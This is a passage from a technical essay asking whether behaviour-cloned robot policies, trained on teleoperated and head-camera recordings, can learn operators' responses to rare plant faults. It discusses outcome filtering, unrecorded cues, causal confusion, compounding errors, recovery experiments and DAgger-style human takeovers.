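People who collect teleoperated datasets habitually discard failed demonstrations, so the data is filtered by outcome. In *RESample*, Xue, Lu and colleagues (2025) supplemented successful demonstrations with examples of a robot going slightly wrong and correcting itself, and average success on four real tasks rose from 40% to 56%. These were execution errors rather than rare industrial faults, but the result suggests that the lack of recoveries had limited the policy's performance.

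Keeping only successful recordings can remove correct responses to plant faults. Suppose a teleoperator is loading the press and a blank will not sit on its worn pins. She tries twice, stops and calls a fitter. That is the right decision, but the part is never made, so the episode is labeled a failure. If the developers delete it, the remaining recordings will show only blanks that eventually went in, and a policy trained on them may learn to keep pushing.

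Quality checks can also flag real faults by accident. When Ye and colleagues combined about 10,200 hours of robot data, they looked for problems such as sudden jumps in motion and mismatches between the commanded action and the robot's actual state. An arm pushing against a jammed part could produce such a mismatch. The team marked 135 hours for exclusion but kept a frame-by-frame record of what they marked, so users can inspect that data and restore it. Developers could treat failed episodes the same way.

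To include filtering in the earlier calculation, let k be the fraction of fault incidents that survive it:

$$\lambda = H \times s \times r \times k.$$

If filtering keeps one incident in five, the five examples expected in a million hours become one, and if it keeps none, the count stays at zero however many hours people record. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't correct for this, because an estimate based on filtered recordings applies only to events that would pass the same filter. A developer should therefore calculate the estimate from the factory's stoppage log.

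### Common stoppages and growing collections

One reply is that small, frequent faults cost factories the most, and that ordinary recordings will cover them well. Zennaro, Battini and colleagues (2018), in *Micro downtime*, studied a bottling line at the Italian company San Benedetto and found that stops of under 15 minutes accounted for 57% of the line's inefficiency. Celin (2015), in *Le microfermate*, a thesis on the same company, adds that factories often ignore such stops because they are hard to detect and seem like part of normal operation. A head camera might therefore record stops that nobody logs, as long as they aren't edited out.

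This reply holds for a large part of an operator's work. A robot that could clear the ten most common jams on a line would be valuable even if it had to call someone for everything else, and by the arithmetic, the recordings would contain enough examples for it to learn from. But short stops can also be rare. Every fault in the General Motors extract lasted less than 15 minutes, including the eight that occurred only once.

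Common faults can also be complicated. In a ten-day report from the same plant, the most frequent pair of linked faults began when a robot's gripper pins failed to extend as it picked up a part. On 14 occasions, a second fault followed, with a message that the robot could not recover from its position and that an electrician should be called. Laxman and colleagues designed their system to find recurring pairs like this one. A recording crew at that plant would have had a fair chance of filming it.

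The other reply is that the collections are growing quickly. According to Labellerr's *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026*, Build AI's collection grew from 10,000 hours in November 2025 to 100,000 in December and about a million in April 2026. NVIDIA has a million hours of its own, with head and hand tracking, and released 100,000 of them in November 2026 (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). In less than a year, the expected count for the once-a-year press fault may thus have risen from 0.05 to 5, if press loading fills 1% of the factory footage and editing doesn't remove the fault. The ten million hours that JD.com wants would raise it to 50.

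For a known fault at a common type of station, this is a strong reply, though its first premise may soon stop being true. The reply is weaker when the new hours are recorded elsewhere, because footage of cooking, for instance, adds no examples of a worn locating pin. Many of JD.com's recordings will show housework, and 易 reports that people have uploaded 37.5 million clips to a platform run by the American robot maker Figure, which pays them to film household jobs such as cooking and tidying.

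Enlarging a collection also increases the variety of faults less than the number of examples of each. As a rough comparison, the number of different nouns in the HubEgo descriptions grew as about the 0.29th power of the hours of video, so ten times as much video would only about double that number. Nobody has shown that types of fault accumulate in this way. If they did, a collection ten times larger would have ten times as many examples of the familiar jams but only about twice as many types of fault.

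Developers could get more rare faults from the hours they already record. Many factories log each stoppage with its time and an error code, as the engine plant did in 2004. A company filming there could use the log to find the footage around every stop, keep it whole and label it with the code. It would have to do this before publishing the footage, because releases like HubEgo remove the location and the worker's identity for privacy, and an outsider can't match a video to a machine's log without those details. Companies may soon have a financial reason to do this too, since 易 reports that ordinary footage could face price competition while complex and scarce recordings may sell at a premium.

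## What a recording leaves out of an operator's judgment

Even if a company kept the footage around every stoppage, a policy trained on it might not learn why the operator responded as she did, because the recording may lack the sound that alarmed her or the note the last shift left. This is the second premise. When a single cue is missing, we can work out what behaviour cloning would teach the policy.

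### When the operator hears something the robot can't

Let o be the recorded observation and u a cue that the operator used but nobody recorded. She takes action a with probability π(a|o,u). The policy never receives u, so the best it can do is to learn her average behaviour over all the values u might have had:

$$p(a \mid o) = \sum_u p(u \mid o)\, \pi(a \mid o, u).$$

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result and calls it policy averaging.

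Take the feeder again, and suppose that 90% of its stops are misfeeds, which the operator clears by hand. The other 10% are faults in the drive, meaning the motor and gears that move the parts. For those she locks the feeder out, which means cutting its power and padlocking the switch so that nobody can start it. The two kinds of stop look the same, but she can hear a damaged drive grinding. In silent recordings, the average is

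$$p(\text{clear} \mid o) = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9, \qquad p(\text{lock out} \mid o) = 0.1.$$

A policy that always chooses the most likely action will clear the feeder every time, so it will be wrong for every drive fault, or 10% of stops. A policy that samples actions at their recorded frequencies will lock out the machine for a misfeed in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of stops and clear the feeder for a drive fault in another 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%, for a total error rate of 18%. More recordings would make the estimate of 0.9 more precise but would not correct these errors.

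A robot that can't hear might do better by not copying the operator. If clearing a drive fault by mistake is more than nine times as bad as a needless lock-out, the best fixed rule is to lock out at every stop. But she never locks out a misfeed, so the recordings contain no examples of this. Weihs and colleagues give a similar case with four doors. One opens with a code and always pays 1. Of the other three, one pays 2 and two lose 2, and their positions change each time. An expert who knows where the good door is goes straight to it. A policy that copies the expert without this knowledge picks one of the three at random and loses 0.67 on average, although it could have learned the code and earned 1.

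The robot could also open the drive housing and look. The operator had no need to, so the recordings don't show that either. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) describes the central difficulty when an expert has private information as the learner's need to explore when the expert never demonstrates exploring.

Teleoperation reduces the problem if the teleoperator sees only the robot's camera images and hears nothing. In tests on a simple grid, Weihs and colleagues found that policies learned more from teachers whose view was closer to their own. A remote operator faced with a silent, stopped feeder would have to look inside or act cautiously, and the recording would show her doing so. But she would probably judge the machine less well than a worker standing beside it.

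A recording can leave out some cues without harming imitation. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) derives a criterion for deciding from a causal diagram whether a learner can imitate an expert who senses different things. *RAIL* (2026) gives a simple condition: there need be no gap between learner and expert if, once we know what the robot observes, the expert's observations don't help us further in predicting her action. For example, if a grinding drive also draws more current, a robot that reads the current may not need to hear the grinding.

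### Learning from the wrong cue

A policy can also learn to rely on something that accompanied a decision without causing it. Suppose the feeder operator wears a head camera and glances at the drive whenever she hears grinding, before locking the machine out. The two kinds of stop now look different in the recordings, so a policy can match her recorded actions almost perfectly by locking out whenever the view turns towards the drive. A robot with a fixed camera would never see that view, and one that copied her head movements too would glance at the drive in a random tenth of stops and lock out each time.

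*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a driving example in which extra information makes a policy worse. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, and drives badly because the light only comes on after braking. If the developers cover the dashboard, the same training produces a policy that responds to pedestrians.

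Checking predictions against held-out recordings doesn't reveal the mistake, because the light and the braking occur together in those recordings too. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving simulator that compared a policy given the car's past positions with one that wasn't. The policy given past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better, but when driving it needed more than twice as many interventions and had almost twice as many collisions.

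Their remedy was to train a network that could ignore any chosen set of inputs, then find which inputs to keep by running the different versions or by asking the expert about situations where the versions disagreed. Both methods need more than the original recordings. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people looked to steer the policy's attention towards the relevant parts of an image. That could help with a pedestrian or a bent part, but if a drive is grinding, the operator's gaze would direct the policy to a drive that looks normal.

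It is unclear whether causal confusion still matters for modern policies. Earlier work found that policies with access to the past tended to repeat their previous action, a tendency called the copycat problem. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that diffusion policies, which produce motions by refining random noise, have the opposite problem and make too little use of past actions. In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) gave one of Physical Intelligence's VLAs a memory, and it performed well without any special measure against causal confusion. They suggest that their large and varied training data may explain this.

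Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, had more trouble with four real tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers for a key. Adding a plain history of camera images made performance worse on two of the tasks, and the average success rate fell from 14.4% to 12.8%. One policy sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows into a bowl when its gripper was empty. In a simulated task, the researchers then trained the policy to track exactly what it needed to remember, the number of buttons it had pressed. This helped on new expert demonstrations, but success at the task itself fell from 56% to 19%. They concluded that the main problem was coverage, because the robot's own mistakes produced histories that the experts' recordings did not contain.

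These results may be compatible. Torne and colleagues' training data included the robot's own attempts and people's corrections, which would supply some of the histories that Mark and colleagues lacked. There would be few such attempts or corrections for a rare plant fault.

In November 2026, Guo, Dong and colleagues reported another form of the problem in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*. They left a large policy unchanged and trained a small program to correct its actions, using an operator's corrections as examples. They prove that giving the small program the action the large policy outputs makes its task equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch, which is too much for a small program with few examples. In simulated trials of placing a soft pad, the large policy succeeded 57.5% of the time on its own. Corrections raised this to 95% when the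 small program received only the size of the large policy's planned movement, but lowered it to 40% when it also received the planned action. The researchers regard causal confusion as a continuing hazard of imitation learning whose fix varies from case to case.

### Decisions that leave no trace

After clearing a jam, an operator may decide not to restart the machine because something still seems wrong. The recording shows a cleared machine and the operator standing still, and it would look the same if she were waiting for a colleague. It doesn't show the options she considered and rejected.

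A policy may fail to copy even the waiting. Suppose the recordings contain many seconds in which a worker stands at a cleared, stopped feeder, and she presses start in 1% of them. A policy that has no memory and chooses independently each second will then have a 1% chance of pressing start each second. The chance that it waits ten minutes is 0.99^600, or about 0.2%. So even if the recordings include an operator who refused to restart the machine for the rest of the shift, this policy would almost certainly restart it.

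A visible action can also be ambiguous. In the drawer search, Mark and colleagues' robot might pull its arm back because the drawer was empty or because it had failed to grasp the key, and the right next step is different in each case.

Some of the first recordings that researchers used to clone skilled operators left out decisions to do nothing. In the early 1990s, Claude Sammut, Donald Michie and colleagues modified a flight simulator to log what people did as they flew. The program wrote an entry only when the pilot changed a control, so it recorded nothing when the pilot looked at the instruments and chose not to act.

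### Cloning operators in the 1990s

*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the flight experiment, in which three people each flew the same route 30 times, from take-off to landing, producing about 90,000 logged events. The researchers divided the flight into seven stages by hand. For each stage, a learning program built four decision trees (chains of if-then rules), one each for the elevator, rollers, thrust and flaps. The resulting autopilots could take off, fly the route and land.

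The researchers had to guess what prompted each of the pilots' actions. They paired each action with the state of the aircraft shortly before it, to allow for reaction time. But pilots also anticipate, and Bain and Sammut write that "there is no way of knowing" what the true stimulus was. A modern recording of a press worker has the same limitation at any frame rate.

Other groups cloned the skills of people who balanced poles, operated cranes or ran machines that cut metal with electric sparks. Bratko (1997), in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, reports that researchers produced successful clones in all of these fields, and that in each they occasionally saw a "clean-up effect", in which the clone outperformed the person it had learned from. Bain and Sammut explain that a pilot's log contains lapses of attention and the corrections that follow. The learning program prunes branches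 of the tree that rest on few or inconsistent examples, so these lapses disappear and the clone flies more smoothly than the pilot.

This is an advantage of copying, and it should carry over to much routine factory work. A policy trained on thousands of press cycles could well seat blanks more consistently than any of the workers. But pruning can remove rare correct responses along with lapses. The policy that always clears the silent feeder has, in effect, pruned the 10% of cases in which the operator locked the machine out. In Bratko's own experiment, the task was to bring a cart to the middle of its track while balancing a pole on it. The program pruned the cart's position from the balancing rules because its influence in the data was too irregular.

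The crane experiments show which skills were hard to clone. Tanja Urbančič and Ivan Bratko recorded six students as they learned to operate a simulated container crane with the dimensions of real cranes in the Slovenian port of Koper. The students had to move a load quickly and stop it swinging. According to *Modelling of control skill by qualitative constraints* (Suc and Bratko, 1999), the recordings of slow, cautious operators were by far the most useful for ordinary cloning. The fastest operator let the load swing widely at first and damped it later, which required exact timing. Typically, well under half of the clones worked, and small changes to the task could break those that did.

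A recording can leave out part of an operator's judgment even when it includes everything she saw. In Bratko's pole-balancing experiment, the students saw only four bars on a screen, and the recordings contained the values of all four. Yet two students said afterwards that they had also relied on how long a value had gone without changing direction. A program using only the current values could not calculate this. Bratko argued that an operator's actions also depend on her current goal, which exists only in her head.

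A clone may complete the task without having learned the operator's method. One student recorded two careful demonstrations and produced several working controllers from them. Bratko examined one of these controllers and found that it reversed the force on the cart about five times as often as the student did.

Suc and Bratko got better results by having their program separately learn the path the operator was trying to follow and how the crane responded to forces. The program could then choose forces to stay on the path, and after learning from the fastest operator's recording, it finished sooner than he had. So researchers can learn something about an operator's goals from recordings if they know what kind of goal to look for. Asking the operators was less reliable. *Learning and understanding human skill* (Urbančič, 2001) notes that their descriptions sometimes contradicted recordings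 of their work.

### What memory and more sensors can repair

A developer could answer the second premise by recording sound, force readings or the machine's own log along with the camera images. Behaviour cloning can use any signal recorded alongside the actions, and the 1990s clones learned from instrument readings alone.

Even an imperfect microphone would help a great deal at the feeder. Suppose it lets the robot correctly identify 95% of misfeeds and 95% of drive faults. In 1,000 stops, the robot would lock out 95 of the 100 drive faults and wrongly clear 5. It would also needlessly lock out 45 of the 900 misfeeds, which is a safer mistake than clearing a drive fault. The robot would make 50 mistakes in total, compared with 100 under the policy without sound, which always clears.

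Touch can help in the same way. Pathak and Krishna's classifier used it to diagnose failed lifts in simulation, but a policy would still have to learn what to do with the diagnosis.

Recordings can capture sound and eye gaze as well as video. *IndEgo* (2025) contains about 197 hours of egocentric video with both, recorded at an industrial research facility, but the people wearing the cameras carried out tasks that the researchers had planned. In much larger collections of real factory work, such as Build AI's, the clips are silent, and nobody can restore the sound afterwards.

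The robot's sensors also need to pick up the cue in much the same way as the sensors used for the recording. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that changing how a quantity is measured can change a cloned policy's behaviour even when the expert's would stay the same. A microphone that picks up the grinding clearly in one hall may barely register it in a noisier one. An operator in the noisier hall would probably walk closer and listen.

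Machine logs create a further risk because they record the operator's own actions. If pressing the stop button immediately adds a "manual stop" entry to the log, a policy may learn to stop only after that entry appears, just as the driving policy waited for the brake light. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the policy only entries made before the operator decided to stop, but would have to know when she decided.

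The clearest recent progress has been in memory. Mark and colleagues replaced the plain history given to the policy with only the images of important events. The researchers defined these events, such as an opened drawer, and a vision-language model detected them. Average success on the four tasks rose to 53.6%, compared with 31.8% for the best earlier method. On one task, plain history did as well once the policy had enough demonstrations, but demonstrations are scarcest for rare faults. Someone must also decide in advance which events matter, which is easy for "the robot cleared the track" but not for the early sign of a fault that nobody has seen.

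Torne and colleagues combined up to 54 seconds of images with a running text summary, which let their robot complete household tasks that required up to fifteen minutes of memory. To produce training examples for the summary, they gave a language model a list of the robot's subtasks and whether each had succeeded. In principle, a summary like this could record that the feeder robot has cleared the same track three times since lunch, and a developer could add the last shift's notes as text. In a later presentation, *Short and Long-Term Memory as an Essential Ingredient for Long-Horizon Manipulation*, Torne (2026) adds that policies with memory learn recovery behaviours. The main example in the earlier paper is changing a grasp after a failed pickup, which corrects an execution error. To use its memory well at the feeder, a policy would need examples of an operator treating the third stoppage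 differently from the first.

More sensing and memory can therefore fill many of these gaps, provided that the cue was physically present or someone wrote it down, and that the robot can obtain it when it has to decide. They can't show the inside of the drive housing, where the operator never needed to look, or the options she rejected. The people recorded for *IndEgo* narrated their thoughts during some tasks, including when they were unsure or had made a mistake. If a worker says "I'm leaving it off, that noise isn't right," a developer can label a decision that would otherwise be invisible. But workers can only report reasons they are aware of, and the pole-balancing students suspected that some of their decisions were reflexes.

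## What a copied policy does in situations it was never shown

However much a company records, its robots will eventually meet situations it didn't record. The third premise is that copied behaviour does not extend to faults missing from the data. A robot can end up in an unfamiliar situation because of its own small errors or because something in the plant changed. Most of the theory is about the robot's own errors.

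### How small errors compound

Unlike a program that labels photographs, a policy affects what it sees next, so one mistake can make another more likely. If a robot sets a blank down slightly crooked, it must then handle a crooked blank, which the recordings may rarely show. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors can compound, with total error growing with the square of the task's length.

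Suppose a task takes T steps and each mistake costs 1. Let ε be the policy's average chance of a mistake per step, measured in the situations that the expert gets into. Compared with the expert, behaviour cloning then has

$$\text{extra cost} \le \varepsilon T^2.$$

Suppose a policy makes mistakes on 0.1% of steps along the expert's own path (ε = 0.001) and a run lasts 500 steps (T = 500), which is ten seconds for a robot that receives 50 commands a second. The bound is then 250 mistakes per run, although the policy would average only εT = 0.5 if it stayed on the expert's path. In the worst case, all of the error falls on the first step, so half of the runs go wrong immediately. In those runs, the robot enters situations the expert never entered and gets every remaining step wrong, for an overall average of 0.5 × 500 = 250 mistakes. If the chance of a first mistake is instead 0.001 at every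 step, and the robot still never recovers, the average is about 107.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that Ross and Bagnell found a task with only three states where the quadratic growth actually occurs. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced the best-known remedy, DAgger, in which the expert supplies the right action for situations that the policy itself reaches.

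The classic bound also assumes that the policy observes everything the expert relied on. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) derives εT² as the special case in which the expert has no hidden information. At the silent feeder, a policy that always clears the track is wrong at 10% of stops even before errors compound.

### When the bound is too pessimistic

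Foster and colleagues proved that behaviour cloning can do much better when it maximises the sum of logarithms described earlier. Their main result assumes that the policy uses the same parameters at every step and is flexible enough to represent the expert. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the performance gap between policy and expert grows in proportion to T instead of T². The gap need not grow with T at all if the total penalty for a run has a fixed limit, as in a press cycle that either produces a good part or doesn't. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap did not widen when the researchers lengthened the task.

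That analysis suits choices between distinct actions, such as nudging a blank or starting the press. Robot motion is continuous, and a policy almost never reproduces a movement exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, faster than εT², even when the expert moves smoothly and the system naturally damps disturbances. The proof involves two systems that the learner cannot tell apart using the demonstrations. Copying the expert's corrections steadies one system but destabilises the other.

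According to the same research, compounding errors can be avoided or limited. The result for naturally stable systems applies to policies that respond smoothly and without much randomness, which many modern policies don't. Compounding is also limited if the demonstrations are varied enough to cover situations near the expert's usual path.

Most modern robot policies use action chunking, which means they carry out several predicted actions before using new sensor readings. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this keeps errors from growing exponentially if the system settles on its own, as a robot arm does when a low-level controller steers it to each commanded position. For less stable systems, they showed that adding small random disturbances while the expert acts can help,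 because the recordings then include the expert's corrections.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) reports that chunking raised average success in simulation from 68.9% to 89.2% on one set of 90 tasks and from 19.8% to 88.7% on another set of ten. For position-controlled arms, the paper's analysis suggests that chunking divides the quadratic rate by roughly the number of actions in a chunk. With ten actions per chunk, the 250 mistakes in our example would fall to about 25.

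Surprisingly, a policy could get this benefit without executing actions in blocks. On the 90 tasks, a policy that chose a new action at every step, but based it on a slightly old observation, succeeded 94% of the time. Lazzati and colleagues explain that the robot had drifted less when it made the older observation, so the situation was more like those in the recordings. Old observations also helped the policy reproduce pauses, such as when a person checks their grip on a drawer handle before pulling.

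The arm's controller matters too. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, calculated that the upper bound on failures from copying errors is tightest with a soft, well-damped controller and loosest with a stiff, poorly damped one. A policy's prediction error on held-out recordings therefore doesn't determine by itself how often it will fail.

None of this guarantees that a policy will correct its errors. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tested this by introducing small errors into running policies. Looking again and replanning often stopped an error from growing, but rarely made it shrink reliably. The paper recommends training policies explicitly on deviations instead of expecting recovery to emerge from ordinary imitation. The 250 mistakes are thus a poor prediction for a modern policy on a routine task, but a policy that stays near the recorded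 path may still be unable to return to it after a larger deviation.

### Drift and plant faults

Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, lists compounding errors separately from "distribution shift", where conditions differ from those in the training data. Compounding errors result from the policy's own actions, whereas a plant fault arises outside the policy. The εT² bound compares the policy with the expert on the same, unchanged machine. If the locating pins wear, the same action has a different result, and a policy that copied every recorded action perfectly (ε = 0) might keep loading blanks that no longer fit.

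Even if the recordings included the fault, mishandling it would barely raise ε. A fault that lasts ten minutes and occurs once in 2,000 hours takes up 1/12,000 of the working time. A policy that did the wrong thing throughout every such fault would add only about 0.00008 to ε, so ε could easily stay below the 0.001 in our example.

Remedies for drift can also worsen a fault or hide it. A position controller pulls a drifting arm back towards its target, but if a jammed part is in the way, it pushes the arm against the part. A policy that has learned to straighten crooked blanks helps when the robot has placed them badly. But if the blanks are crooked because the pins are worn, the policy may straighten every blank for a week and hide the wear from anyone who only counts finished parts.

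In theoretical work, a plant fault corresponds roughly to a change in the dynamics, the rules by which actions lead to results. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) addresses imitation under arbitrary changes in the dynamics, with a learner that can stop instead of always acting. When a plant fault is unfamiliar, stopping may often be the best a copied policy can do.

### A direct test of recovery from failed starts

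In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well policies on real robots recover from failures they were never shown. They used four tabletop tasks: inserting a brush into a tube, sweeping rubbish into a dustpan and emptying it, fitting a round disk into a groove, and stacking two cubes. They ran each policy 20 times per task from a normal start and 20 times from a failed one, for 80 runs of each kind.

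The failed starts were mild. In the brush task, the robot had missed the tube but still held both objects. In the sweeping task, some rubbish remained on the table. A person would try again, and the robot had five minutes to do so.

| Demonstrations used for each task | Success from normal starts | Success from failed starts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 robot successes | 37.5% | 0% |
| 50 robot successes, 300 human successes | 45.0% | 0% |
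| 50 robot successes, 300 human recoveries | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| 50 robot successes, 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| 50 robot successes, 50 robot recoveries, 300 human successes | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| 50 robot successes, 50 robot recoveries, 300 human recoveries (simple mixture) | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| The same data with the EgoRecovery method | 80.0% | 85.0% |

The human demonstrations are egocentric videos, with wrist cameras added. Three hundred videos of people succeeding did not improve recovery when the training data included no robot recoveries. Training on fifty robot recoveries raised the success rate to 52.5% when the robot started from a failure. It also improved success from normal starts, presumably because the robot makes mistakes on those runs too.

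The 8.8% figure should worry companies that plan to rely on head cameras. Even when people filmed the right kind of recovery, the policy could hardly use it without examples of a robot making a similar one. A hand and a gripper touch objects differently, and the video doesn't show which robot commands would produce the correction.

Ge and colleagues' method transfers very little from the human videos. For each moment of a recovery, it reduces the upcoming hand movement to four numbers that describe how large the correction is and how it unfolds over time. These numbers leave out the direction of movement, which the policy learns from robot data. A second part of the network, called a gate, estimates whether the robot needs to recover and weakens the influence of the four numbers when it doesn't. When the researchers forced the gate to stay open, success from normal starts fell from 80% to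 70%.

The improvement over the simple mixture, from 71.2% to 85.0%, is less certain than the jump from zero. The 95% confidence intervals, 60.5–80.0% and 75.6–91.2%, overlap slightly, and the researchers trained each policy only once.

The method could save a lot of work, because people recorded about 517 recoveries an hour with their own hands and only 49 with the robot. With 80 robot recoveries and no human videos, the success rate from failed starts was 60%. Replacing 30 of the robot recoveries with 300 human ones, which took about as long to collect, raised the rate to 85%. Replacing 60 with 600 raised it only to 75%, so robot examples were still valuable.

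The result of zero out of 80 shows that successful demonstrations can leave a policy with no ability to recover, but not that they always will. It does support scepticism, because it is hard to believe that a policy that can't retry after missing a tube will cope with a worn feeder track. But this was a fairly small policy that failed on most normal starts as well, and a larger one with broad pretraining might have retried without being taught to.

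The 85% also covers only a narrow range of failures. Ge and colleagues varied the failed positions but took them from the same families of failure as the training examples, and they limit their conclusions to related failures within a task. Every failed start was an execution error. The tube was always wide enough for the brush, so trying again could always work. If the tube had been bent, the right response would have been to give up on it, and none of the recoveries demonstrated that.

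### What large models can improvise

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stronger policy, a vision-language-action model (VLA) from Physical Intelligence with about five billion parameters. The researchers trained it on robot demonstrations, human video and web material, as well as failed or clumsy attempts, many of them by the company's earlier models. Labels recorded each attempt's speed, quality and mistakes. When the researchers run the robot, they prompt the model for top quality and no mistakes.

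Failed recordings are often deleted, but labeling them is a promising alternative. On a laundry task, adding lower-quality demonstrations kept improving the model when they were labeled, but could make it worse when they weren't. A factory could label its fault recordings in a similar way.

According to Ai and colleagues, π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data and 60–80% of the time on tasks that are new altogether or new to a particular robot. In one test, it folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms on which no laundry folding had been recorded, and succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced teleoperators, also folding shirts with those arms for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time. The policy adapted what it had learned on a smaller robot by gripping the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms, whereas demonstrators on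 the smaller robot had often tilted the gripper.

Another test is more relevant to faults, because a faulty machine may look like a working one, and a policy may then carry on as usual. In the training data, robots cleared tables by putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Ai and colleagues told π0.7 to do the reverse, and it managed this much better than the company's earlier models, which tended to repeat the sorting they had been trained on. The team had also collected data for moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but not the other way round. When told to move food from the microwave to the fridge, π0.7 also needed computer-generated images of the intended result. So a large model can depart from the behaviour it was trained on, at least when someone tells it to.

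Longer unfamiliar tasks required more guidance. The robot data contained no examples of cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, and Ai and colleagues write that simply asking the robot to do such a task would not work. A person instead talked it through the task with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used recordings of this coaching to train a second policy to issue the instructions, and the robot did about as well as it had with the human coach. An operator might be able to teach a robot to clear a new kind of jam in the same way, without controlling its movements directly, though she would still have to work out what was wrong.

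It is hard to tell how new these tasks were, because similar appliances appeared in the human videos and in data from other organisations. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish definitively which tasks the model had never seen. They suspect that the model often recombines familiar skills, and argue that this is what generalisation consists of. Factories may benefit in the same way, since a large dataset could include a useful repair that nobody set out to record.

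### New objects, new tasks and new faults

The word "unseen" covers several kinds of novelty. The table shows what was new in each of these tests and where the robot could have gotten the right response.

| Test | What was new | Source of the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Kareer and colleagues, spice rack | The kitchen | Human videos from that kitchen |
| Kareer and colleagues, eggs | The sorting rule | Human videos of sorting |
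| Ai and colleagues, housework | The kitchens and bedrooms | A person's instructions |
| Ai and colleagues, shirts | Doing the task with these arms | Demonstrations on other robots |
| Ai and colleagues, air fryer | The task | Step-by-step coaching |
| Ge and colleagues, failed starts | The exact failed position | Recoveries from similar failures |

In every row, a person had already worked out what to do and shown or told the robot. None of the tests introduced a plant fault, so none measured whether a robot can work out a response to one. The joint-locking experiment described earlier came closer, and the policy performed worse even after the joint worked normally again.

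The tests of large models are still relevant to faults, because much of an operator's response to a fault is ordinary movement, such as pressing a stop button, opening a guard, or lifting out a part and setting it aside. A model that can operate an unfamiliar air fryer on instruction could probably do many of these things at an unfamiliar machine. The third premise is therefore too strong as a claim about movement. Reliability would still be a problem, since a 60–80% success rate means that 20–40% of attempts fail, and a failed attempt to lock out a machine can injure someone.

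The premise is more plausible as a claim about deciding which movements to make. At the feeder, the robot would have to suspect the track instead of the part and look for evidence. Neither the shirt-folding nor the air-fryer test required anything like this. A language model might eventually take over from the coach and supply the diagnosis. The models tested in *FactoryBench* were poor at this, but newer ones may do considerably better, especially if they can direct the robot to open a cover or feel whether a part is loose. If such a system repeatedly diagnosed machine faults absent from its training data, that would be strong evidence against the third premise. The diagnosis would come from the language model's knowledge of machines, while the copied policy carried out the model's instructions.

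## Learning from human takeovers

In Ge and colleagues' tests, policies rarely recovered from a failed start until their training data included recoveries performed with the robot itself. The usual way to collect such recoveries is to let a policy run and have a person take over when it goes wrong. Takeovers are the main way to supply what the recordings lack, so the fourth premise, that additional data does not fully close the gap, depends heavily on how much policies can learn from them.

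### DAgger and its guarantee

Most work on takeovers builds on DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which has five steps:

1. Record an expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the policy and log the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert supply the right action for each of those situations.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier data and train a new policy.
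5. Repeat from step 2 several times, then keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

At the press, the first policy might sometimes set a blank down crooked, which the original recordings rarely show. After one round, the data includes crooked blanks and what the expert would do about each.

For plain behaviour cloning, the bound was εT². *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* proves that, with enough rounds, DAgger finds a policy for which

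$$\text{extra cost} \le u\,T\,\varepsilon + \text{a constant}.$$

Here ε is the error rate in the situations that the policies themselves reached during training. The new quantity, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert handles everything afterwards. The earlier example had 500 steps and an error rate of 0.001. If a mistake affects only the step on which it happens, u is 1 and the bound, ignoring the constant, falls from 250 mistakes to 0.5. If the expert needs five steps to correct the mistake, u is 5 and the bound is 2.5.

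In the worst case, u is as large as T and the bound is no better than the one for behaviour cloning. This matters for plant faults because some can't be undone. An expert can straighten a crooked blank in a second, but if the robot starts the press on a scrap of metal and cracks the tool, the rest of the run is lost whoever takes over.

The guarantee also requires the expert to give the right answer in every situation the policy visits, and it is only useful if the policy can learn those answers. A policy that can't detect the sound of the feeder's drive grinding will get some stops wrong no matter how many rounds of training it has, so ε can't fall to zero.

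### Letting a person decide when to take over

People find it hard to act as the expert in DAgger. In the simplest version, the expert keeps choosing actions while the policy controls the robot, so the expert never feels the effects of those choices. Another version switches control between the two at random at every time step. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that a person experiences this switching as a lag in the controls and may overcorrect, which makes the examples worse. Both versions can also let a half-trained policy control a real machine.

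In the human-gated version, a person watches the policy run and takes over when they judge that it has entered an unsafe situation. The person then has uninterrupted control until the robot is safe again, and only this stretch goes into the training data.

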